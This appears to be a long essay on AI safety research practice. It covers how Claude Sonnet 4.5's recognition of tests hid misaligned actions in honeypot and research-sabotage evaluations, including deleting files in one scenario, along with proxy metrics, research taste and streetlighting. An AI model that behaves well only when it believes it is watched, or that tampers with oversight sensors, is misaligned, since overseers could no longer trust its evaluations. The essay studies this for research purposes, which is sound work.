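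| Test | How often the model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the scenario about trade secrets, suppressing one of the directions led the model to delete the files.

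The widely quoted figure of 8% is the highest result from 14 directions. Most of the others gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. With 100 prompts, a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 15% could easily produce eight bad actions, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. But disturbing the model probably doesn't explain the effect alone, because the model took no misaligned actions when the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength.

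*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that the tests were measuring test awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's results support a milder conclusion. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. If Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should have produced similar rates. It nearly did in the honeypots, but in the sabotage scenarios the rate rose only to a few percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model really was better behaved and that recognition accounted for part of the improvement. The suppression was incomplete, though, so recognition may account for more than these figures suggest.

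Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, also couldn't rule out that test awareness had partly caused the model's low deception rates.

The DeepMind team cites this comparison as another case in which SAEs failed to beat a simpler method, since the best direction came from a single pair of short texts. That seems right for the honeypots. But in a separate set of automated audits, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of two directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The researchers also used different strengths for the two kinds of direction, because they wanted to learn about the model, not rank the methods. The result therefore shows that a simple method was good enough, but not that it was better.

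### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The DeepMind team accepts that this applies to proxy tasks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie.

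A score can mislead people through plain luck as well as through a flaw like this one. Say that a method's score is its true value plus an independent error, that both follow a normal distribution, and that their variances are $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If we measure everything relative to the average method, the expected true value of a method with score $p$ is

$$E[G \mid p] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, p$$

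With both variances equal to 1, half of any high score is luck, on average. The best of ten methods will score about 2.2 on average but have a true value of about 1.1. For the best of 100, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.8. Trying more methods still helps, but the researcher will think it has helped twice as much as it has.

The usual remedies work well against this kind of error. On a held-out task that played no part in choosing the method, the best of 100 would score 1.8 on average, which would reveal the exaggeration. Adding a second proxy with independent errors would also improve the choice. If the researcher averaged the two proxy scores, the best of 100 would have a true value of about 2.0 instead of 1.8.

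Subhash and Josh at first found that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but they were comparing the best test scores of each kind of method. When they had to choose a method using validation data, as a real user would, they could no longer reliably pick the better one. In another comparison, SAE probes that read every word of a text beat ordinary probes that read only the last word on 19.6% of datasets. That fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Subhash and Josh say they had wanted SAEs to win, which is a good reason for other researchers to choose their baselines before they see any results.

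These remedies don't help when all the proxies have the same flaw. Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on three tests of misbehaviour, and averaging them would only have made someone more confident in that result. A new test would probably have given zero as well if the model had recognised it as a test. The financial-crimes test was more informative than the other two because the model rarely mentioned being tested during it. A second proxy is useful to the extent that it would fail for different reasons from the first, and people usually have to judge this without measuring it.

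In a review of the DeepMind team's programme from April 2026, the reviewer supports the programme but thinks its central unsolved problem is that proxies drift away from their goals. The team recommends that researchers regularly attack their own proxy, for instance by asking what they would miss if they looked only at this number, and change the task if it no longer tracks the goal. The reviewer calls this a good habit but not a solution, because it doesn't tell researchers how to notice the drift before they have wasted months.

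There is no general answer, but a partial one is to examine how a model got its score, as Anthropic did with its Claude models. Its researchers became suspicious of the zero because they read the transcripts, in which the model kept writing that the scenarios looked like tests. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's account of what it did next with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku showed many clear signs of recognising scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime as tests. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour, so it chose not to publish them in full, even though they would have made the model look good.

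This method works only while models reveal that they recognise a test. In the trade-secrets scenario, Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention being tested, yet its behaviour changed when the researchers suppressed a direction linked to recognising tests. In such cases, people may have to examine a model's internals to discover that a behavioural test has stopped working. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

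In a 2026 forum post, a critic objected to judging interpretability work by its results on tasks. The critic distinguishes two measures of progress, understanding and useful results, and expects the second to displace the first because it is easier to assess. Interpretability tools also take more resources to build and run than simple methods that never look inside a model, which puts them at a disadvantage when judged by useful results. The critic's example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The technique's developers acknowledge that the descriptions may include things that are not in the activity, so it may fail on both measures.

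For work that aims only to reduce risk, the comparison with simple methods seems fair. If a sentence in the prompt makes a model accept being shut down, a more complex method is unnecessary. Researchers could also apply this kind of comparison to the critic's example by giving the describing model only the original text, without the internal activity, and checking whether its descriptions are just as accurate. If they are, the technique adds nothing beyond what the model can get from the text.

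The critique is stronger where the simple methods may stop working. A commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues agrees that people can often explain a current model's behaviour well enough without looking inside it, but thinks that this may not last. A tool that loses to simple methods today could then be the only one that works when it matters. The DeepMind team responds by adding conditions to the task that imitate the future. For example, future models may produce work too advanced for people to check, so researchers could let only a weaker model, and not themselves, read a current model's output. A simple method that depends on reading the output would then lose its advantage. Researchers can only guess whether such a condition matches future models, and a researcher who likes a particular tool could easily choose conditions that favour it.

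The team thinks that some problems have no good enough proxy yet. For example, future models might reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and the team considers detecting deception in them extremely important. But it knows too little about what such models will look like to study this productively, so it would rather wait until they exist. Waiting avoids months of work on the wrong task, but researchers will then start with no methods of their own at about the time companies begin to use these models.

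## Research taste: how it is learned and how far it can be trusted

A team has to use its judgement to decide whether to wait for better models or start now with a doubtful proxy, because no measurement can settle the question. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste. Neel Nanda uses the term broadly, to cover both the choice of problem and decisions during a project, such as which odd result to follow up and which experiment would separate two explanations. He groups these together because he thinks good judgement is a fairly general skill, so someone who gets better at one of these decisions often gets better at the rest. If so, researchers can get better at choosing problems by practising on smaller decisions, whose results they see sooner.

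### Four parts of taste

Nanda breaks taste into intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic picture and conviction.

Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising, dull or suspicious. Nanda describes feeling excited when he sees unexpected structure and flinching when something is messy. The conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the subject. In interpretability, this includes how language models work inside, which techniques exist and what each can show. This knowledge lets a researcher explain an intuition or overrule it. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems in the field are open, what people have already tried, and which results would make advanced AI go better. Conviction is enough belief in a direction to keep going when experiments fail.

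Suppose a model that has learned to write insecure code gives itself a low rating for alignment. A researcher with good intuition feels that this is worth an hour. Their conceptual framework leads them to expect that training on code won't change an answer about human values, so the low rating is surprising. They also know, from their strategic picture, that companies often train models on narrow data, so the effect could matter outside the laboratory. They need some conviction to carry on when the next few questions get ordinary answers.

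People can learn much of the conceptual framework and strategic picture by reading and asking questions. Intuition takes longer because it depends on seeing the outcomes of many decisions. Nanda thinks conviction comes mostly from personality, and he is wary of it. He says people usually develop it well before accurate intuitions, and he often mentors newcomers who are far too attached to a flawed idea. Conviction about a project is therefore weak evidence that the project is good, particularly when the researcher is new.

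### Learning more from each project

Nanda compares a researcher's taste to a neural network that starts with poor settings and needs many varied examples. Examples of problem choice arrive months apart, so he advises researchers to learn more from each one.

His main method is for the researcher to write down, before an experiment, what they expect to happen and why the idea seems good, and then check afterwards. This produces evidence quickly. Suppose someone makes five predictions a week at 80% confidence, but only 65% of such predictions come true. Under the same formula that gave 14 years for judging a researcher's choice of projects, revealing this overconfidence would take about 63 predictions, or about three months. But most of these predictions will be about experiments, so they show whether the researcher understands the project and give little evidence of whether it was worth choosing.

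Nanda also recommends a research log, a weekly review, and a post-mortem after each project or phase. In the post-mortem, the researcher asks what worked, what was surprising, and whether the outcome came from luck, execution or a judgement call. Someone who remembers only that a project failed may conclude that the topic was bad, when the log would show that a bug took up six of the ten weeks.

The log is worth keeping as the work happens, because a researcher who writes the post-mortem from memory will probably make the story neater than it was. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) try to reconstruct how ideas changed during real projects. They point out that papers rarely give the order of events, that only the researchers know why they took each step, and that people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Code versions and experiment logs can confirm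 the order later, but not the reasons.

Papers are another source of examples. Nanda suggests reading the method first and predicting the results before looking at them. He warns that published papers are a biased sample, because failures seldom appear, and that even great papers contain flaws. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, give some idea of what a reader of published work misses. They sorted 1,947 machine learning papers, including rejected submissions, by the kind of move each made, such as decomposing a problem. They found 15 patterns, and every cluster of rejected papers fitted one of them. Someone who reads only successful papers could easily learn the patterns and think they had learned what makes a paper succeed. (A language model did the final sorting in a single attempt, so another run might not produce exactly 15.)

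### When people should trust an intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to agree on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict outcomes reliably, and the person must have had enough practice, with adequate feedback, to learn those cues. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests detect it. Their intuition meets both conditions, because sick babies show similar signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but the cues available to them predict very little.

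Much of a researcher's daily judgement passes this test. Training runs fail in familiar ways, and someone who suspects a bug can check within the hour. Choosing a problem provides much worse feedback, partly because results take months and partly because researchers see the outcomes only of projects they take on. Someone who avoids a whole kind of problem because of their taste may never come across the evidence that this was a mistake.

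It is harder to say how regular the environment is. Some warning signs, such as the lack of an obvious first experiment, probably stay useful for decades. Others depend on the current generation of models, so a researcher can become very good at recognising projects that would have worked three years ago but would not work now. In late 2023, for example, a readable feature in a sparse autoencoder looked like a sign that the tool would soon be useful in practice, but that sign turned out to be unreliable. A researcher whose only quick feedback comes from reviewers may also learn to predict what reviewers like rather than which projects will work.

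Kahneman and Klein warn that people feel confident in their intuitions whether or not the conditions for skilled intuition hold, so people can't use their confidence to judge whether an intuition is reliable. They also warn that people can be skilled at some tasks in their profession but not others, and may not notice where their skill ends. Practice on small research decisions may therefore not carry over to large ones. Nanda hopes it does, but he presents this as his own view and doesn't test it. He also expects strategic taste to develop more slowly than taste in experiments.

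Machines, at least, can learn something like research taste when they have enough outcomes to learn from. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests how well language models predict the effects of changes to AI training and use, based on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research environments. The models ranked untried changes in an environment much better when they had knowledge drawn from real experiments there. Their rank correlation rose by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect order. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. This is some reason to keep logs of experiments, but the test was far more regular than a research field, because each environment stayed fixed while the changes varied, and every experiment had a known result.

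Human researchers can also speed up their feedback by guessing what a mentor will say about an idea and then asking. They get an answer at once, but they learn only whether they agree with the mentor.

### What agreement can and cannot show

Two people who agree about a proposal can both be wrong. If they disagree about which of two proposals is better, though, and one of the proposals really is better, exactly one of them is right. So if two judges agree on a share $A$ of such choices, their average accuracy $a$ must satisfy

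$$\frac{1-A}{2} \le a \le \frac{1+A}{2}$$

The lower limit applies if they are wrong every time they agree, and the upper limit if they are right every time. If the two are equally accurate, do better than chance and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$. This gives

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

| Agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy if mistakes are independent |
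|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 62% |
| 68% | 16% | 84% | 80% |
| 77% | 11.5% | 88.5% | 87% |

Low agreement thus limits how good the judges can be, but high agreement doesn't show that they are good, since people who trained in the same places and read the same forums are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, measured agreement among AI safety researchers in 2026. It started from 93 research proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which gives newcomers four months to work on an empirical project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have inspired these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each, 135 proposals in all.

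Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals. Four of them rated each set of three, from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher), and said how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question and revised its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so persuading a partner could not alone raise the figure.

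| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion didn't help. But agreement reached 68% on the judgements that people still held with strong confidence after discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging could not.

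The evidence for this result is thin, though it would be very useful if it held up, because a researcher could then ignore lukewarm opinions and act on firm ones. The 68% rests on 58 comparisons, about a fifth of the total after discussion, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 80%. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that person's agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%. The six others who reported strong confidence had between two and eight comparisons each. The result also doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people who are confident for the same mistaken reason will agree with each other.

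Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from the clearest cases. It contains 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, with a limit on how often any proposal could appear. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as that researcher in an estimated 77% of pairs, based on the 85 where their scores for the two proposals differed. The estimate ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes.

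The 77% is how often human experts agreed with one other researcher, on pairs chosen because that researcher saw a large difference. Baig and colleagues call this accuracy, and people sometimes quote it that way. Two people supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs. Someone choosing between two decent projects usually sees a gap of one point or none, and pairs that close were excluded.

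### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
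| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In almost a third of the cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or missed earlier work. These problems have little to do with taste, and careful reading and a literature search would fix most of them.

When researchers disagree about a project because they expect different results, they can often test who is right. If one person thinks a deception detector will work on unfamiliar models and another doesn't, they could run a pilot before either commits four months. Evidence will not settle a disagreement in the same way when researchers give different weight to qualities such as novelty. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project that checked whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model, because it was a sensible first step.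 Her partner thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking. Colleagues can avoid a lot of argument by first working out which kind of disagreement they have.

The study has other limits. Ten people from two organisations can't represent the field, and some of them rated proposals outside their specialism. A model wrote all the proposals, and heavy filtering left few that were very good or very bad; 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. It is harder to agree on the order of similar proposals than to agree that a bad one is bad, so the 53% figure may well understate how much taste researchers share. The most serious limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the study couldn't check whose ratings were correct. If one researcher had rated every pair correctly and the other nine had not, the results would have shown only that this researcher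 often disagreed with colleagues.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied what happened when researchers carried out ideas that reviewers had scored in an earlier study. The ideas were short research proposals in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with text. Human experts had written some, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea from a topic they had chosen, without saying where it came from. Humans had written 19 of these ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out the idea and writing a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without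 knowing who had the idea.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried them, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterward, the human ideas scored slightly higher, though with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that difference is statistically significant.

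The human ideas kept nearly the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness after they were carried out, but this doesn't show that reviewers judged individual proposals well, because the ranking can change while the average stays the same. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between individual ideas' scores before and after. For the AI ideas, excitement beforehand had a moderately negative correlation with excitement afterwards. A funder who had backed the proposals that reviewers found most exciting would have gained little from the reviews.

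Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to see what the reviewers had missed before the projects were carried out. At that stage, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and judged how good the resulting paper would be. They rarely thought about the baselines, the choice of metric or the cost of running the method. One AI-generated idea excited reviewers partly because it included ratings by native speakers of several languages. The person who carried it out replaced these with automatic ratings to save time and money, and reviewers then criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Six AI-generated ideas lost their human ratings in this way, but excluding them from the analysis didn't change the overall result.

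A fairly easy remedy is to ask, when reviewing a proposal (including one's own), what the simplest competing method is, what resources the experiment will need, and whether the project would still be worth doing if the proposed method turned out only slightly better than the simple one.

The scores after execution are still opinions, and they partly reflect how well one person carried out the idea. But the reviewers had seen results, so their opinions are a better test than a second reading of the proposal would be.

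### Predicting which method will win

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used benchmark results instead of opinion to determine outcomes. They collected pairs of methods that researchers had compared in published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which method in each pair had scored better on most of the benchmarks. The descriptions of the methods left out the results.

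Twenty-five NLP experts, five to a topic, judged 45 pairs across five topics and spent about nine minutes on each answer. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time. Much of that agreement arises because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, not because the experts share a mistaken view. Five people tossing coins would each match the majority 69% of the time. A figure of 75.1% implies that any two experts agreed on about 55–63% of the pairs, which is not far from the safety researchers' 53%.

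To test whether a few experts have excellent taste but are outvoted, Wen and colleagues took the best of the five experts on each topic. Together, these experts got 60% right. Luck inflates that figure, because they were chosen after the answers were known. With nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently would get 69% on average. The experts' answers overlapped a little, so the fair comparison is somewhat lower than 69%, but the 60% is no sign that any of them have excellent taste.

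Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarised related papers. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. Chance could account for that margin, though Wen and colleagues call it large. The result on the full test set is much firmer, with 77% of 1,585 pairs correct. The system also got 21 of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects right (63.6%), but that sample is again small enough for luck to matter.

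Without this training, leading models scored around 50%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh, because a model got credit only if it gave the same correct answer when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. A later paper on NLP, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), similarly reports that cheap fine-tuned models match or outperform frontier models. Models seem to learn something from thousands of past outcomes that experts don't pick up in a normal career. The system gives no reasons, though, so a researcher can use it to rank ideas but would learn little about why one is better.

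### From NLP to safety

Some safety research closely resembles what these studies tested. One of the five topics Wen and colleagues used was alignment, and six of the 43 projects that Si and colleagues followed were about safety. Anyone developing a jailbreak defence or a training method that reduces sycophancy can expect to be about as bad as the NLP experts at predicting which version will work, and should probably run small tests early instead of debating the options.

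The findings carry over less directly to problem selection. Wen and colleagues had experts compare two methods for the same goal, and Si and colleagues studied ideas for new ways of prompting a model, within set topics. Neither study covered whether the goal was worth pursuing. Safety researchers have to judge that too, with even less feedback, so it would be surprising if they did it well when experts failed at the easier task.

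There are two reasons to think taste is better than these results suggest. First, Wen and colleagues took both methods in each pair from the published literature, so the pairs probably included few hopeless ideas. If taste mainly helps people avoid such ideas, comparing two published methods would miss most of its value. Second, the judges worked quickly and on other people's ideas. A researcher choosing a project can spend a week reading, talking to people who have tried something similar and running a pilot, and much of what looks like good taste may come from that preparation. None of these three studies was designed to measure how often experts can spot an idea that will fail badly, which would be useful to know.

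### Citations as a measure of taste

Because outcomes take so long to appear, some researchers measure taste by citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive. Under this definition, good judgement means picking the paper with the higher total. Baig and colleagues mention TastyBench, a 2025 forum post, as another attempt to measure taste by citation counts or by how quickly citations accumulate.

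Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one clearly more cited than the other, and trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model was equally accurate on papers from 2025, which were published after those it was trained on. Training still improved accuracy, though by less, when both papers had links to the same faculty member or covered very similar topics, so the model wasn't just recognising famous laboratories and fashionable subjects.

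The model was trained only on citations, but it also became better at predicting reviewers' scores and online attention. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned something general. They may well be right, but all three measures reflect what other people notice. A model could predict that very well and still be unable to predict whether the work reduces any risk.

The work on human institutions that Critch praised had eight citations, while one of Byrnes's papers on multiferroics has about 1,700. Much of the safety-relevant use of research also happens inside AI companies and may never produce a citation.

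Citations can also come late, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract little notice for years before becoming influential. An abstract usually says what the researchers found, which someone choosing a problem doesn't yet know, so 82.7% is a poor guide to how well a model would do at that stage.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes training models on a related measure, publication records, which show what fields published and how prestigious the journal was. These records have the same weakness, and it may be worse in AI safety, where researchers often publish useful work on forums rather than in journals.

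Tong and colleagues used a citation-trained judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. Three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas. Given the results when Si and colleagues tested AI ideas, a high score on paper is weak evidence that an idea would work, especially when the reviewers are AI models.

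### AI models as judges of proposals

AI systems can now write more proposals than anyone has time to read, so it matters whether they can also sort them. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs in TASTE. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Newer models weren't reliably better, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 51%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

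The models had two weaknesses. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions said not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs prompted by the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

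Examples of researchers' past ratings helped some models and not others. In their explanations, the models often relied on crude rules about a particular person, such as that this researcher gives low scores to projects built on artificial data. A human newcomer who practises by predicting a mentor's answers could fall into the same habit while appearing to learn taste.

Baig and colleagues also asked the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models mostly preferred the proposal they considered more important. The human researchers' preferences had little relation to the models' ratings of importance, and they tended to favour proposals that the models considered more novel and less tractable. The models may be bad at recognising importance, or the researchers may have rewarded novelty, which their instructions encouraged to some extent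 by contrasting good proposals with typical model output. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how the proposed research would turn out. If it is the second, a model could score lower for having better priorities than the researchers it was supposed to match.

Some other evidence suggests that novelty is a poor guide. In HindSight, a study cited by Zhao and colleagues, ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to resemble later research. Fluent writing can mislead a judge too. Li and Chen took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting it look up other papers did not prevent this.

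People may be nearly as easy to mislead. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 research proposals and entered the two they considered best in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship, without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One finished 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The result reflects poorly on the model and also on the judgment of the three researchers, who had thought the last-placed proposal was among the best of the 40.

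A model with weak judgment can still be useful if it is cheap to run. If a model has a 60% chance of picking the proposal researchers would prefer from any pair, it can run a knockout among eight proposals. The best proposal has to win three rounds, so it comes first 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% if winners are picked at random. That is an improvement for a list no one would otherwise read, but the model still eliminates the best proposal nearly four times out of five.

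## Choosing problems because they are easy

When neither people nor AI models can reliably pick the best proposal, researchers may instead judge work by something they can see, such as whether it is producing results. This can lead to streetlighting, which means working on a problem because progress on it is easy to see, not because it matters. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because there is light there.

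Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* gives an example from medicine. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that effectively steadied their heartbeat. In the early 1990s, cardiologists realised that the drugs were also killing about 56,000 patients a year. They had concentrated on irregular heartbeats because those were quick to measure, and had overlooked deaths.

Choosing an easy problem is often sensible, though. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the keys are under the light, where a search would find them 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that they are in the park, where a search in the dark would find them 10% of the time. Searching under the light succeeds 22.5% of the time and searching the park 7.5%, so it makes sense to start under the light. The drunk's mistake is searching there when he already knows the keys are in the park. Preferring tractable problems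 is sound when a researcher also weighs their importance. Streetlighting means choosing a tractable problem without checking whether its importance is close to zero.

### How a field could drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, claims that most of AI safety is now streetlighting. His main explanation doesn't require anyone to choose badly:

1. People can easily see whether a project is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure its effect on humanity's survival.
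2. Researchers deciding whether to continue, and funders deciding whether to pay, respond to the progress they can see.
3. People working on hard problems usually have little to show.
4. They therefore tend to leave, while people on easy problems stay, and most of the field ends up on easy problems whether or not those are valuable.

Wentworth gives the example of two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice looks for a way to elicit a model's knowledge. She learns why this is hard, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but that kind of progress is hard to measure.

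The effect builds up over time. Suppose 100 people join a field every year, half starting on hard problems and half on easy ones. If 60% of the people on hard problems leave the field each year, compared with 20% of those on easy ones, the field settles at about 83 people on hard problems and 250 on easy ones. Among those who have stayed for at least three years, 96% work on easy problems.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views could justify racing if read loosely, so the company adopts a version of them that supports racing even more strongly. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* who thought the post did more harm than good still agreed that companies have an incentive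 to believe alignment is easy.

Two researchers' comments under Wentworth's post offer some evidence that visible progress matters as much as he says. One wrote that nearly all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should, and that the commenter would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. The other had spent months on the hard version of the problem several times, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. These are anecdotes from people who felt strongly enough to comment, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

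It is less clear how much the field loses when people leave. Alice was right that she was getting nowhere, so the field lost little when she left. The loss comes from people who would have succeeded eventually. One commenter gives Darwin and Einstein as examples of scientists who went years without publishable results on their main questions. After one year without results, a funder can't easily tell such a person from Alice. Longer grants would help, and one commenter wants some newcomers to have one or two years of funding without a six-month deadline. Alice could also publish what she tried. Another commenter recalled that cognitive neuroscientists wasted a lot of effort repeating studies that others had run but never reported because the studies found nothing.

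### Flinching

The fact that some people leave doesn't explain why newcomers also prefer easy problems, so Wentworth adds a psychological claim, illustrated by Carol, who works on the same problem as Alice. Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its mistakes and ruin the feedback needed to fix them. She wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors, can't see where to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier.

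In Wentworth's account, Carol finds her reasons after choosing what to work on. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that partial progress is useful, or that her work will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about her reasons, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

But a careful person could honestly give the same reasons. Rohin Shah's case for partial safety measures, for example, deserves an answer. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation if you argue them out of the first. If that is true, nothing a researcher says could show that they haven't flinched.

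Watching people work would be a better test, and a little evidence of that kind exists. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game on the first attempt and apparently kept adding convenient assumptions. A commenter who teaches people to reason aloud sometimes gets them stuck on purpose. They usually go quiet, but the commenter thinks this is when they start doing real mental work.

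Someone else asked whether flinching happens, since researchers can earn respect by pointing out new difficulties. Someone replied that five years earlier, people had openly said that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. But people who say this have looked at the hard problem and decided that they can't work on it and still meet those needs, which supports Wentworth's claim about incentives more than his claim about reflexes.

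### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they aren't. He refers readers to his own earlier posts and one by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the argument. Soares expects that an AI system's capabilities will at some point generalise much better than its alignment, and he thinks current research neglects this problem.

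Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, replied to Wentworth with a comparison to older experts on language processing, who used to insist that neural networks imitated only the surface of language, so making them larger brought real intelligence no closer. That view has become much harder to defend. Wentworth answered that useful work has to be general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, when several other things will have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. Gao pointed out that when GPT-2 appeared, nobody knew whether it was a first step towards general AI or an amusement, and that many academics disliked it.

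The two disagreed less about interpretability, one of the field's most popular research directions. Wentworth thought that 90% of it was bad, but that it could plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

Working on hard problems can also waste years. Another commenter guessed that alignment researchers had lost as much by persisting with doomed approaches as by streetlighting. Theorists disagree about what the hard parts are. For instance, Paul Christiano once published 27 points of disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the field's best-known thinkers. An experiment on a current model can at least fail, but someone who has picked the wrong hard problem may get no result that would warn them.

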